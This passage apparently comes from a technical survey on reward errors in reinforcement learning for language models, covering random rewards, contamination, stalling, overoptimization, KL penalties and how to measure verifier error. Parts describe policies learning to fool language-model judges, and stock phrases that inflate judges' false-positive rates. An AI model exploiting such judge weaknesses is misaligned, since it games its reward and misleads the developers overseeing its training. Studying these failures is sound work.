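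Changing the clipping rule is also not a general remedy for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang trained GRPO variants with half the labels wrong, including two that changed the clipping rule. Each of those two failed on at least one benchmark to beat ordinary GRPO, trained on the same data, by more than 2 points.

### Testing the contamination explanation

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced any problem.

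They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance. But the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in requiring up to ten steps of calculation with decimal answers, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random one gave full credit or none. The experiment therefore shows that random rewards don't help Qwen on every task, but it doesn't show that memorization explains the difference.

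The contamination and clipping explanations can also both be true. In Wu and colleagues' account, memorization makes the correct tokens very likely, and clipping then favors them because they are likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the same process inside Qwen and describes layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model gets it right only after training, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

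Part of the gain may come from underestimating the untrained model's accuracy. Qwen's untrained model performs much worse with the official chat format than without it, and Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought its score up to the level it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same starting models. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting accuracy, and in several cases the trained model was worse than the untrained one under a proper evaluation.

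### Testing the model-strength explanation

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are right, so fewer wrong answers receive a reward by accident. They measure the harm by how much of the advantage that correct answers should get is lost. For a group of $G$ answers with $n$ correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, this loss is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with either 14 or 2, so the formula doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. The loss equals the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given to the correct answers. A small loss therefore means that there was little to learn from the rewards in that group, and does not explain why random rewards should help. The formula does help explain another of their observations, that accuracy fluctuates less in models that are usually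 right.

Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the proposal better than the formula does. The Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not clearly improve, but two stronger models did. These results show the effect is not confined to Qwen's mathematics models, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

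Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on higher-quality data. Each version generated answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both versions then trained on each set of answers with identical random rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

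| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident can't explain the difference. Better answers helped both versions, as Chen and colleagues would expect. The problems were synthetic, so memorized test questions can't explain the gains either.

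In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have changed how it used abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

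The average effect also varied widely. Across twelve versions from the later stage of OLMo's training, the mean change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions rose by more than 10 points on average. The highest mean came from eight runs, four of which accounted for nearly all of the gain, so its standard error is roughly 10 points. The best single runs show that a large gain is possible, but choosing them by their test scores uses information about correctness that the random rewards did not contain.

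### Random rewards as a control

*Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 conference version, recommends random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control. To test whether a noisy verifier helps, a developer would also train the same model with random rewards, using the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, and compare averages over several seeds. The random rewards should be positive about as often as the verifier accepts answers, because the acceptance rate affects the size of GRPO's steps. The developer should also measure the untrained model's accuracy under its best ordinary prompt, since otherwise gains from learning the answer format may be mistaken for real improvement in both runs.

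If random rewards improve a model as much as the verifier does, the gain is no evidence that the verifier tracks correctness. Even when the verifier does better, the difference does not capture everything it contributed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, but both runs initially strengthened the same coding habit, and only the run with correct rewards later moved away from it as the model got better at solving problems in words. Testing models from several families on problems written after their training data was collected would show more clearly which gains depend on accurate rewards. Shao and colleagues' AIME results give a hint of this. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, no reward other than the correct answer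 raised scores by more than 4.5 points. However, the 2025 set has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

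## Following the true reward over a whole training run

An update that passes the one-step test can lead, over thousands of steps, to a policy that almost stops learning, and the fastest route to the best answer can start with an update that fails the test.

### A faulty reward that wins in the long run

Shang and colleagues study a prompt with one best answer, one mediocre answer and some bad ones, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Suppose there is one bad answer and the policy gives the best, mediocre and bad answers with probabilities 0.01, 0.6 and 0.39, so the average true reward is 0.10. One run trains on the true reward, and another trains on a faulty reward that scores the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad one. The table gives the initial rates of change with exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer.

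| | Logit, true reward | Probability, true reward | Logit, faulty reward | Probability, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | +0.0090 | −0.0008 | +0.0198 | +0.0003 |
| Mediocre answer | +0.4200 | +0.2011 | −0.0120 | −0.0012 |
| Bad answer | −0.4290 | −0.2004 | −0.0078 | +0.0009 |
| Average true reward | | +0.3605 | | −0.0015 |

Under the true reward, the best answer has the largest advantage, 0.9 compared with 0.7 for the mediocre one. But the mediocre answer is 60 times as common, so its logit rises about 47 times as fast and the best answer loses probability. The average reward still climbs quickly because the mediocre answer is replacing the bad one.

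Under the faulty reward, only the best answer has a positive advantage, so it becomes more likely from the start. The mediocre answer's logit falls faster than the bad answer's, so the bad answer gains some of the probability that the mediocre answer loses, and the average true reward declines. The alignment is −0.10, so this update fails the one-step test.

The same equations lead to the opposite conclusion when followed over the whole training run. Time here is the learning rate times the number of steps, and the figures are approximate.

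| | Training on the true reward | Training on the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward at time 11 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Lowest average true reward | 0.10, at the start | 0.06, at time 26 |
| Lowest probability of the best answer | 0.03%, at time 4,300 | 1%, at the start |
| Best answer reaches 50% | Time 17,000 | Time 36 |

A developer who compared the two runs at time 11 would wrongly keep the true-reward run. The faulty run overtakes it at about time 38, and the true-reward run then stays near 0.8 for thousands more units of time. Halving the best answer's starting probability roughly doubles the time the faulty run needs and quadruples the time the true-reward run needs.

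The initial variance of the reward over the policy's answers doesn't predict this outcome either. It is 0.77 for the true reward and only 0.04 for the faulty one. Shang and colleagues point out that training on the true reward slows because the variance collapses later, when the policy gives almost nothing but the mediocre answer.

### How long a policy can stall

Besides exact gradients and a single prompt, Shang and colleagues' theorem on such delays assumes very small steps and orthonormal features (in effect, separate logits). The mediocre answer has a positive true reward, and all the bad answers share a reward of zero or less. Let $p_0$ be the starting probability of the best answer, and let the target be an average true reward above the mediocre answer's. For small enough $p_0$,

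$$t_{\text{true}} \ge c_1\, p_0^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{faulty}} \le c_2\, p_0^{-1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards and the target, and the faulty reward again scores the mediocre answer as low as the bad ones. As $p_0$ shrinks, the difference between the two times exceeds any limit.

The proof shows that training on the true reward first drives the policy towards almost always giving the mediocre answer. While bad answers remain, the mediocre answer's logit grows much faster than the best answer's, so the best answer keeps losing probability. This continues until all answers except the mediocre one have a combined probability of at most about $p_0^{14/13}$. The gradient is then at most a constant multiple of this combined probability, so moving away from the mediocre answer takes time at least proportional to the inverse of that probability. Under the faulty reward, the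 mediocre answer never has a positive advantage, and the policy shifts directly towards the best answer.

The theorem's conditions are strict. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers must have between 4% and 8% of the probability. The example above meets neither condition, nor do Shang and colleagues' simulations. In those simulations, the best answer started at 5% to 15% and the mediocre one at 50%, yet the policy stalled with both sampled and exact gradients. The theorem proves that long stalls can happen, but it gives no practical threshold for when to expect one.

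It also guarantees less than the example might suggest. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as $p_0^{-1/13}$, so making the best answer a million times rarer increases the ratio by a factor of about 2.9. The example's ratio of nearly 500 comes from solving that particular case.

With exact gradients, a stall delays convergence but does not prevent it. Lu and colleagues guarantee convergence within a number of steps that grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the best answer reaches during training. In the example, that probability falls from 1% to 0.03%, which raises the guaranteed limit on steps by a factor of nearly 900. Sampling makes the stall worse, because at 0.03% only about one in 190 groups of 16 answers contains the best answer, and the other groups carry no information about it. Methods that escape corners faster, such as the natural gradient, shorten this kind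 of stall.

The delay can grow or disappear depending on how similar the answers are. If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, every step towards the mediocre answer also lowers the best answer's logit, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never reach the best answer. If the two are similar, rewarding the mediocre answer also raises the best answer's logit. When they are extremely similar, the policy may need the mediocre answer's reward to find the best one. A rough draft of a correct proof might therefore deserve reward, while a plausible answer that uses an incompatible method might not.

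### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up giving the bad answer | The policy can find the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | Harmful: the policy can stall at the bad answer | The bad answer starts out more likely than the best one |
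| An answer gets a wrong score below the policy's initial average | Usually benign | The answer is not the best one |
| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time | The answer starts rare enough for the planned length of training |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids a stall | The mediocre answer starts out more likely than the best one |

The second row is the stalling theorem with the two rewards swapped. If the designer considers the middle answer as bad as the worst one, but a judge gives it 0.8, the judge's score causes the same stall. Whether the same pair of scores helps or harms training therefore depends on which score the designer intends.

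The third row holds because exact gradients never lower the average observed reward. An answer that scores below the average at the start therefore stays below it, and its own contribution to the update always lowers its logit. Its probability can still rise for a while, as in the faulty run above, where the bad answer goes from 39% to about 42% before it disappears. Rewarded answers with similar features can also raise its probability.

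The fourth row is the earlier bound for rare answers, which offers little protection over a long run.

Scoring a mediocre answer too low helps a policy that gives the best answer 1% of the time, but if the policy never gives the best answer, the error removes the only useful difference between its sampled answers. So a developer can't tell from the verifier alone whether an error will help or harm training, and a reward that suits one model may be a poor choice for the next.

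### Choosing a reward model by its harmful mistakes

Developers usually evaluate learned reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of test examples in which the model scores the preferred answer above all the alternatives. This treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware* version that forgives a wrong ranking if all the dispreferred answers score below the policy's own average. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer, $y^-_k$ for the others and $\tilde V$ for the policy's average observed reward on the prompt, an example counts as correct if

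$$\max_k \tilde r(y^-_k) < \max\{\tilde r(y^+),\, \tilde V\}$$

Computing this requires sampling some answers from the policy before training, which costs little compared with the training itself.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models and three runs for each combination. They used the RLOO algorithm and prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to likely answers, as the theory suggests, did not consistently help.

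For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harm-aware accuracy was a useful but imperfect guide to which reward model would raise the true reward most. Of the 13 reward models, the one with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain, 0.374, while the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, 86.4%, produced a gain of 0.278. However, the second-largest gain, 0.329, came from a 2-billion-parameter reward model with the lowest ordinary accuracy and the second-lowest harm-aware accuracy.

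The choice of policy mattered even more with the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward, which ranked 82.8% of the examples correctly. Training with it raised the true reward of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.220 and lowered that of the 1-billion-parameter version by 1.945. Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, so it can't distinguish these outcomes. Harm-aware accuracy was lower for the smaller model, 85.0% compared with 89.2%, but those figures gave no reason to expect a collapse.

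Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models that uses other prompts, predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. The highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark's official leaderboard produced the second-smallest gain in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Partial credit

If a task has two requirements, a developer can give half a point for each or reward only answers that meet both. When full correctness is the goal, giving half points can cause the kind of stall described by the stalling theorem, because an answer that meets only one requirement is bad but still gets a mediocre score.

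Shang and colleagues compared giving partial credit with rewarding only fully correct answers. They added two constraints to each of 4,000 prompts, such as a rule that the response must start with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, sampling 96 answers per prompt. When the model initially met one constraint noticeably more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one under partial credit, but could learn both when only full correctness was rewarded. When it initially met both about equally often, both reward designs tended to work. Llama and OLMo models showed the same pattern.

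Once every answer meets the easier constraint, the only scores left are 0.5 and 1. Because GRPO standardizes scores, these produce exactly the same advantages as 0 and 1, so the two designs are equivalent from then on. The harm from partial credit must therefore occur earlier, while a growing share of answers meets the easier constraint and answers that meet both are becoming less likely, as happens to the best answer in the three-answer example.

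Rewarding only full correctness is unreliable when fully correct answers are rare. In the main experiment, it taught both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest, even with a fixed random seed, because the outcome depended on whether the model sampled enough correct answers. For some constraint pairs with very different starting rates, partial credit taught both constraints and the stricter reward failed. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported representative ones, so the experiment doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

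They also cite evidence that when a model almost never gives a fully correct answer, starting with partial credit and later switching to rewarding only full correctness can beat using the strict reward alone. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from while correct answers are too rare to sample, and the switch removes the incentive to settle for partly correct answers.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

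A policy that stalls is optimizing too slowly. In *overoptimization*, the opposite problem, the observed reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains overoptimization geometrically. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt, this is the list of answer probabilities, so the possible policies for three answers form the triangle described earlier. The expected reward is linear on this shape, so the true and observed rewards each have one fixed direction of steepest increase. The angle between these directions is the angle between the two reward vectors after subtracting from each its unweighted average over all the answers.

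Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for a sound answer, a flashy but flawed one, and a poor one.

| | True reward | Observed reward | Probability at the start | At the edge | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1 | 0.9 | 33% | 47% | 0% |
| Flashy answer | 0.3 | 1 | 33% | 53% | 100% |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

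The angle between the two rewards is 48 degrees. Because this is below 90 degrees, the steepest path on the observed reward also raises the true reward while the policy is inside the triangle. Along this path, probability moves from the poor answer to both of the others. Once the poor answer has no probability left, the path turns to follow an edge of the triangle. There the policy can gain observed reward only by replacing sound answers with flashy ones, which lowers the true reward. A softmax policy follows a curve and never quite touches the edge, but it approaches the same end point, so its true reward must also rise and then fall.

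In larger problems, the path meets many such boundaries and turns at each one. After each turn, the observed reward rises more slowly, which makes the new direction more likely to lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the faulty and true rewards makes a decline less likely but doesn't determine the outcome. In the stalling example, the angle is 55 degrees, larger than the 48 degrees here, yet training on the faulty reward leads to the best answer.

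Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward rises and then falls in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They blended two randomly drawn rewards in different proportions to get observed rewards at many distances from the true one. The effect appeared in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't apply to language models.

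### Stopping before the decline

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the true and observed rewards is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the gain in observed reward per unit of distance moved satisfies

$$\frac{\Delta \tilde V}{\|\Delta p\|} < \|\tilde r_c\| \sin\theta$$

where $\tilde r_c$ is the observed reward minus its average over all the answers. Past this point, some reward within the permitted angle would decline. If the gain per unit of distance only ever shrinks, as it does on the steepest path, the rule also gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point on that path.

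In the table's example, the first leg gains 0.78 per unit of distance and the second only 0.07. With $\theta$ at 48 degrees, the second leg's gain is below the threshold of 0.58, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward peaks. It would stop there for any $\theta$ above about 5 degrees, including cases where the true reward would have kept rising. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

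Commenters on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by the same researchers, objected that the rule assumes away the real problem. They argued that in the famous examples, such as a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes, the measure was completely wrong in situations that arose only after people began to pursue it, rather than slightly wrong everywhere. One of the researchers replied that the angle between two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, so it can be large even when the rewards agree on everything a policy currently does.

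The theorem still holds under that reply, but the rule becomes hard to use. For a language model, weighting all possible answers equally puts almost all of the weight on meaningless text. A developer can estimate how often a judge errs on the model's current answers, but the theorem needs a bound that also covers answers the model might learn to give.

### Measuring overoptimization in language models

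The classic measurement came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized a policy against each of them with PPO. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, the gain in true reward closely followed

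$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher true rewards and weaker declines. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. *Direct alignment* methods skip the reward model and train on preferences directly, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them too.

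Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline in true reward. If the observed reward were the true reward plus such noise, selecting answers with higher observed reward would still raise the true reward, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors must have some other structure, at least among the highest-scoring answers.

A later study asks how far a given amount of preference data can support optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of the possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons between answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence from the initial policy and $q$ the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

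$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

Both the divergence from the initial policy and the number of comparisons limit the gain. If the initial policy ignores the reward, a policy at divergence $K$ from it can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2qM$ suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Permitting less divergence wastes data, and permitting more risks overoptimization.

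Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and three smaller reward models trained on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons contained no noise. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fit almost as well. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula holds, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

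This law predicts the height of the peak but not the decline after it. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing further against such a model may not help, but it never lowers the expected true reward. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the right divergence for a policy-gradient run remains untested. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples.

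### What the KL penalty does to an overrated answer

Developers usually limit overoptimization with a KL penalty, whose strength is written $\lambda$ here. The optimal policy again multiplies each answer's initial probability by an exponential, here $e^{\tilde r(y)/\lambda}$, and rescales. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this solution to isolate the effect of reward errors. With $\pi_r$ for the optimal policy under the true reward and $\pi_{\tilde r}$ for the one under the observed reward,

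$$\pi_{\tilde r}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_r(y)\; e^{(\tilde r(y) - r(y))/\lambda}$$

An error that is the same for every answer cancels, as it does in the policy gradient. But if an answer's reward is 0.5 too high, its probability relative to correctly scored answers is multiplied by 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 1, and by 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

Suppose the initial policy gives a right answer 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 69.9% of the time, and a strange wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The judge correctly scores right answers 1 and ordinary wrong answers 0, but it scores strange wrong answers 1.5.

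| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Right answer | Strange wrong answer | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 0.3% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 75.5% | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 3.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 1.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.49 |

Relaxing the penalty from 1 to 0.2 raises the true reward, because the correct part of the reward takes effect first. Relaxing it further makes the strange answer dominate the policy, while the observed reward keeps improving. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the loss of true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The factor on each answer does grow exponentially, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

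Random errors, by contrast, call for a weaker penalty because they leave the policy too close to its reference, as El Mansouri and colleagues showed. But weakening the penalty to overcome noise also magnifies any error that favors particular answers.

Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy may work no better than stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy settle earlier and so acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

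The formula describes the optimal policy, but real training may end well short of it. In tests on summarization and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO earned substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at every KL divergence they tried. The result also depends on the path training takes. Under the observed reward in the last example, the right answer is mediocre, scoring 1 to the strange answer's 1.5, but it starts out 300 times as common. Plain gradient ascent with little or no penalty would concentrate on the right answer first and could stay there for a very long time. A run that ended during this stall would look like a success, but it could end with the strange answer if training continued.

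## Measuring reward errors and correcting the gradient

The KL penalty should be weaker when the verifier's errors are random and stronger when the verifier overrates some answers, so a developer needs to know which errors it makes before choosing a remedy. The developer needs to measure these errors more than once, because the answers the verifier grades change as the policy learns.

### Estimating J from labeled answers

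The measurement needs a *trusted check* that is more reliable than the verifier and doesn't share its faults, such as a human expert or a much larger test suite. Rechecking answers against the same key doesn't help if the key may be wrong. A panel of language models can also be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges made the same mistakes so often that they were worth about two independent votes.

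Suppose the developer samples answers from the current policy and labels them with the trusted check until there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 80 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate is then 20%, the false-positive rate is 30%, and $J$, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.5. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

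so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. That is enough to show that the verifier beats chance, but it is imprecise for a correction that divides by $J$, since $1/J$ could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove a more cautious bound. With $m$ answers of each kind, the estimate of $J$ is within $\sqrt{2 \log(80)/m}$ of the truth with 95% probability. This bound is 0.30 for 100 answers of each kind and 0.11 for the 747 of each kind used in their GSM8K experiments.

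Finding 100 right answers is expensive if the policy is right only 1% of the time, because the developer must label about 10,000 answers. It can be cheaper to label a sample of accepted answers and a sample of rejected ones, then convert the results. If the verifier accepts a share $a$ of all answers, and the share of wrong answers is $w_1$ among the accepted and $w_0$ among the rejected, then

$$\rho^+ = \frac{a\,w_1}{a\,w_1 + (1-a)\,w_0}$$

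With 40% of answers accepted, 60% of those wrong, and 93% of the rejected ones wrong, the false-positive rate is again 30%.

Drawing one answer per prompt is better than drawing a whole group. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, verifier failures within groups of eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, though shared prompt difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 200 answers from 25 groups provide about as much information as 42 independent ones.

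The wrong answers used to measure the false-positive rate should also come from the policy itself. El Mansouri and colleagues created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A reward model may detect these errors more easily than a policy's own mistakes, so the false-positive rates they measured may be lower than those in training.

### How often real verifiers err

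The first two rows of the table come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and the other three are estimates that El Mansouri and colleagues made with altered solutions.

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
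| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, and they do so more often outside mathematics. On general science questions they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. Their settings matter as much as their rules. An audit tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the reference, and the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The audit also found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a verifier with different settings.

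Language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and some inputs raise their error rate far above its average. Single symbols and stock openings such as "Let's solve this step by step" raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. An ordinary sample of the policy's answers may contain no such inputs, so the developer should also test the judge on them deliberately.

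Overall error rates can hide differences between prompts. One verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with this verifier would often get no reward for solving the hardest problems, where it had the most to learn.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between answers with different features. In the example with 100 wrong answers, suppose 25 contain the phrase "as required" and the verifier accepts all of them, but it accepts only 5 of the other 75. The overall false-positive rate is still 30%, but the verifier is fairly reliable except when the phrase appears. Estimating a separate rate for each category requires more labels, because with only ten wrong answers in a category, an estimated rate of 30% has a standard error of 14 points.

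Error rates also drift, so the developer should repeat the labeling during training, particularly after a sudden rise in observed reward. The false-positive rate of one reference-free verifier rose from 32% to 83% when a stronger model generated the answers. That comparison was between different generators, not within a single training run, but reward errors also increase during training when the policy's majority answer serves as the label. In one such run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the observed reward kept rising.

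### Tracking the true reward during training

Between these labeling rounds, the developer can apply the trusted check to a fixed set of held-out prompts and plot the result beside the observed reward. If the error rates stay constant and the held-out prompts resemble the training prompts, the two should be related by

$$\tilde V = \rho^+ + J\,V$$

With a false-positive rate of 30% and $J = 0.5$, a rise in true accuracy from 40% to 60% should raise the observed reward from 0.50 to 0.60. If the observed reward reaches 0.75 instead, the verifier's error rates have changed. Assuming it still rejects 20% of right answers, it now accepts about 68% of wrong ones, and $J$ has fallen to about 0.13. This happens before true accuracy declines, so comparing the observed reward with its expected value can give an earlier warning than tracking accuracy alone.

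The held-out set must be large enough to detect a change in accuracy. At 50% accuracy, 500 problems give a standard error of 2.2 points, while the 30 problems in one year's AIME give 9 points. Using the same problems at every checkpoint reduces the noise in the comparison.

Some kinds of damage may not show up in average accuracy. In a study of training on majority votes, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. The developer should therefore also record which problems the policy can solve when given several attempts.

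Answer length is easy to measure and may also help detect reward errors. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, answers to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens after training on only wrong labels and 1,343 after training on clean ones. But shorter answers can also mean that a model has become more efficient, so a change in length is only a reason to check true accuracy.

The trusted check can also fail if it is another language model. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and learned to fool the stronger judge used in place of the true reward. If both judges share a weakness, the observed and "true" rewards rise together and the plot doesn't reveal the problem.

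### Comparing gradients with trusted ones

Measuring accuracy reveals a harmful update only after it has happened. A developer with a trusted check can test the update's direction beforehand by scoring the same batch of answers with both the verifier and the trusted check, then computing the cosine similarity between the two resulting gradients.

If the observed and trusted gradients come from different prompts or answers, sampling noise lowers the cosine between them even when the verifier is perfect. The cosine between gradients from two trusted batches of the same size provides a baseline. If that baseline is 0.2, an observed gradient that also has a cosine of 0.2 with the trusted gradients is about as well aligned with them as another trusted gradient would be.

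*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to choose training problems. The method computes the average gradient on a small validation set, then computes a gradient for each candidate problem from 16 sampled answers. It ranks the candidates by their gradients' cosine similarity to the validation gradient and trains on the top quarter, 1,280 out of 5,120. It repeats the selection as the policy changes.

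To test it, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and replaced the rewards for half of the problems with coin tosses.

| Selection method | Corrupted problems selected, step 0 | Corrupted problems selected, step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |
| Similar gradients within the training set | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
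| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |

A common way to find informative problems is to choose those with a success rate near 50%. This did badly because problems rewarded by coin toss also have a success rate near 50%. GradAlign removed many corrupted problems, but by step 100 nearly a third of the problems it selected were still corrupted. It used about 65% more computation than training without selection.

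On a different task, ten validation problems worked almost as well as a hundred. But the validation problems must resemble the intended task, or the method selects training problems for the wrong task.

The experiment tested coin-toss rewards, whose expected gradient is zero, so it doesn't show that the method would catch an exploitable error, which has a consistent gradient. The same language-model judge scored the training and validation answers. If that judge had overrated a certain phrase, the error would have appeared in both gradients and made them look better aligned. A developer who wants to detect errors in a judge needs to score the validation answers some other way.

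### Buying labels where they matter most

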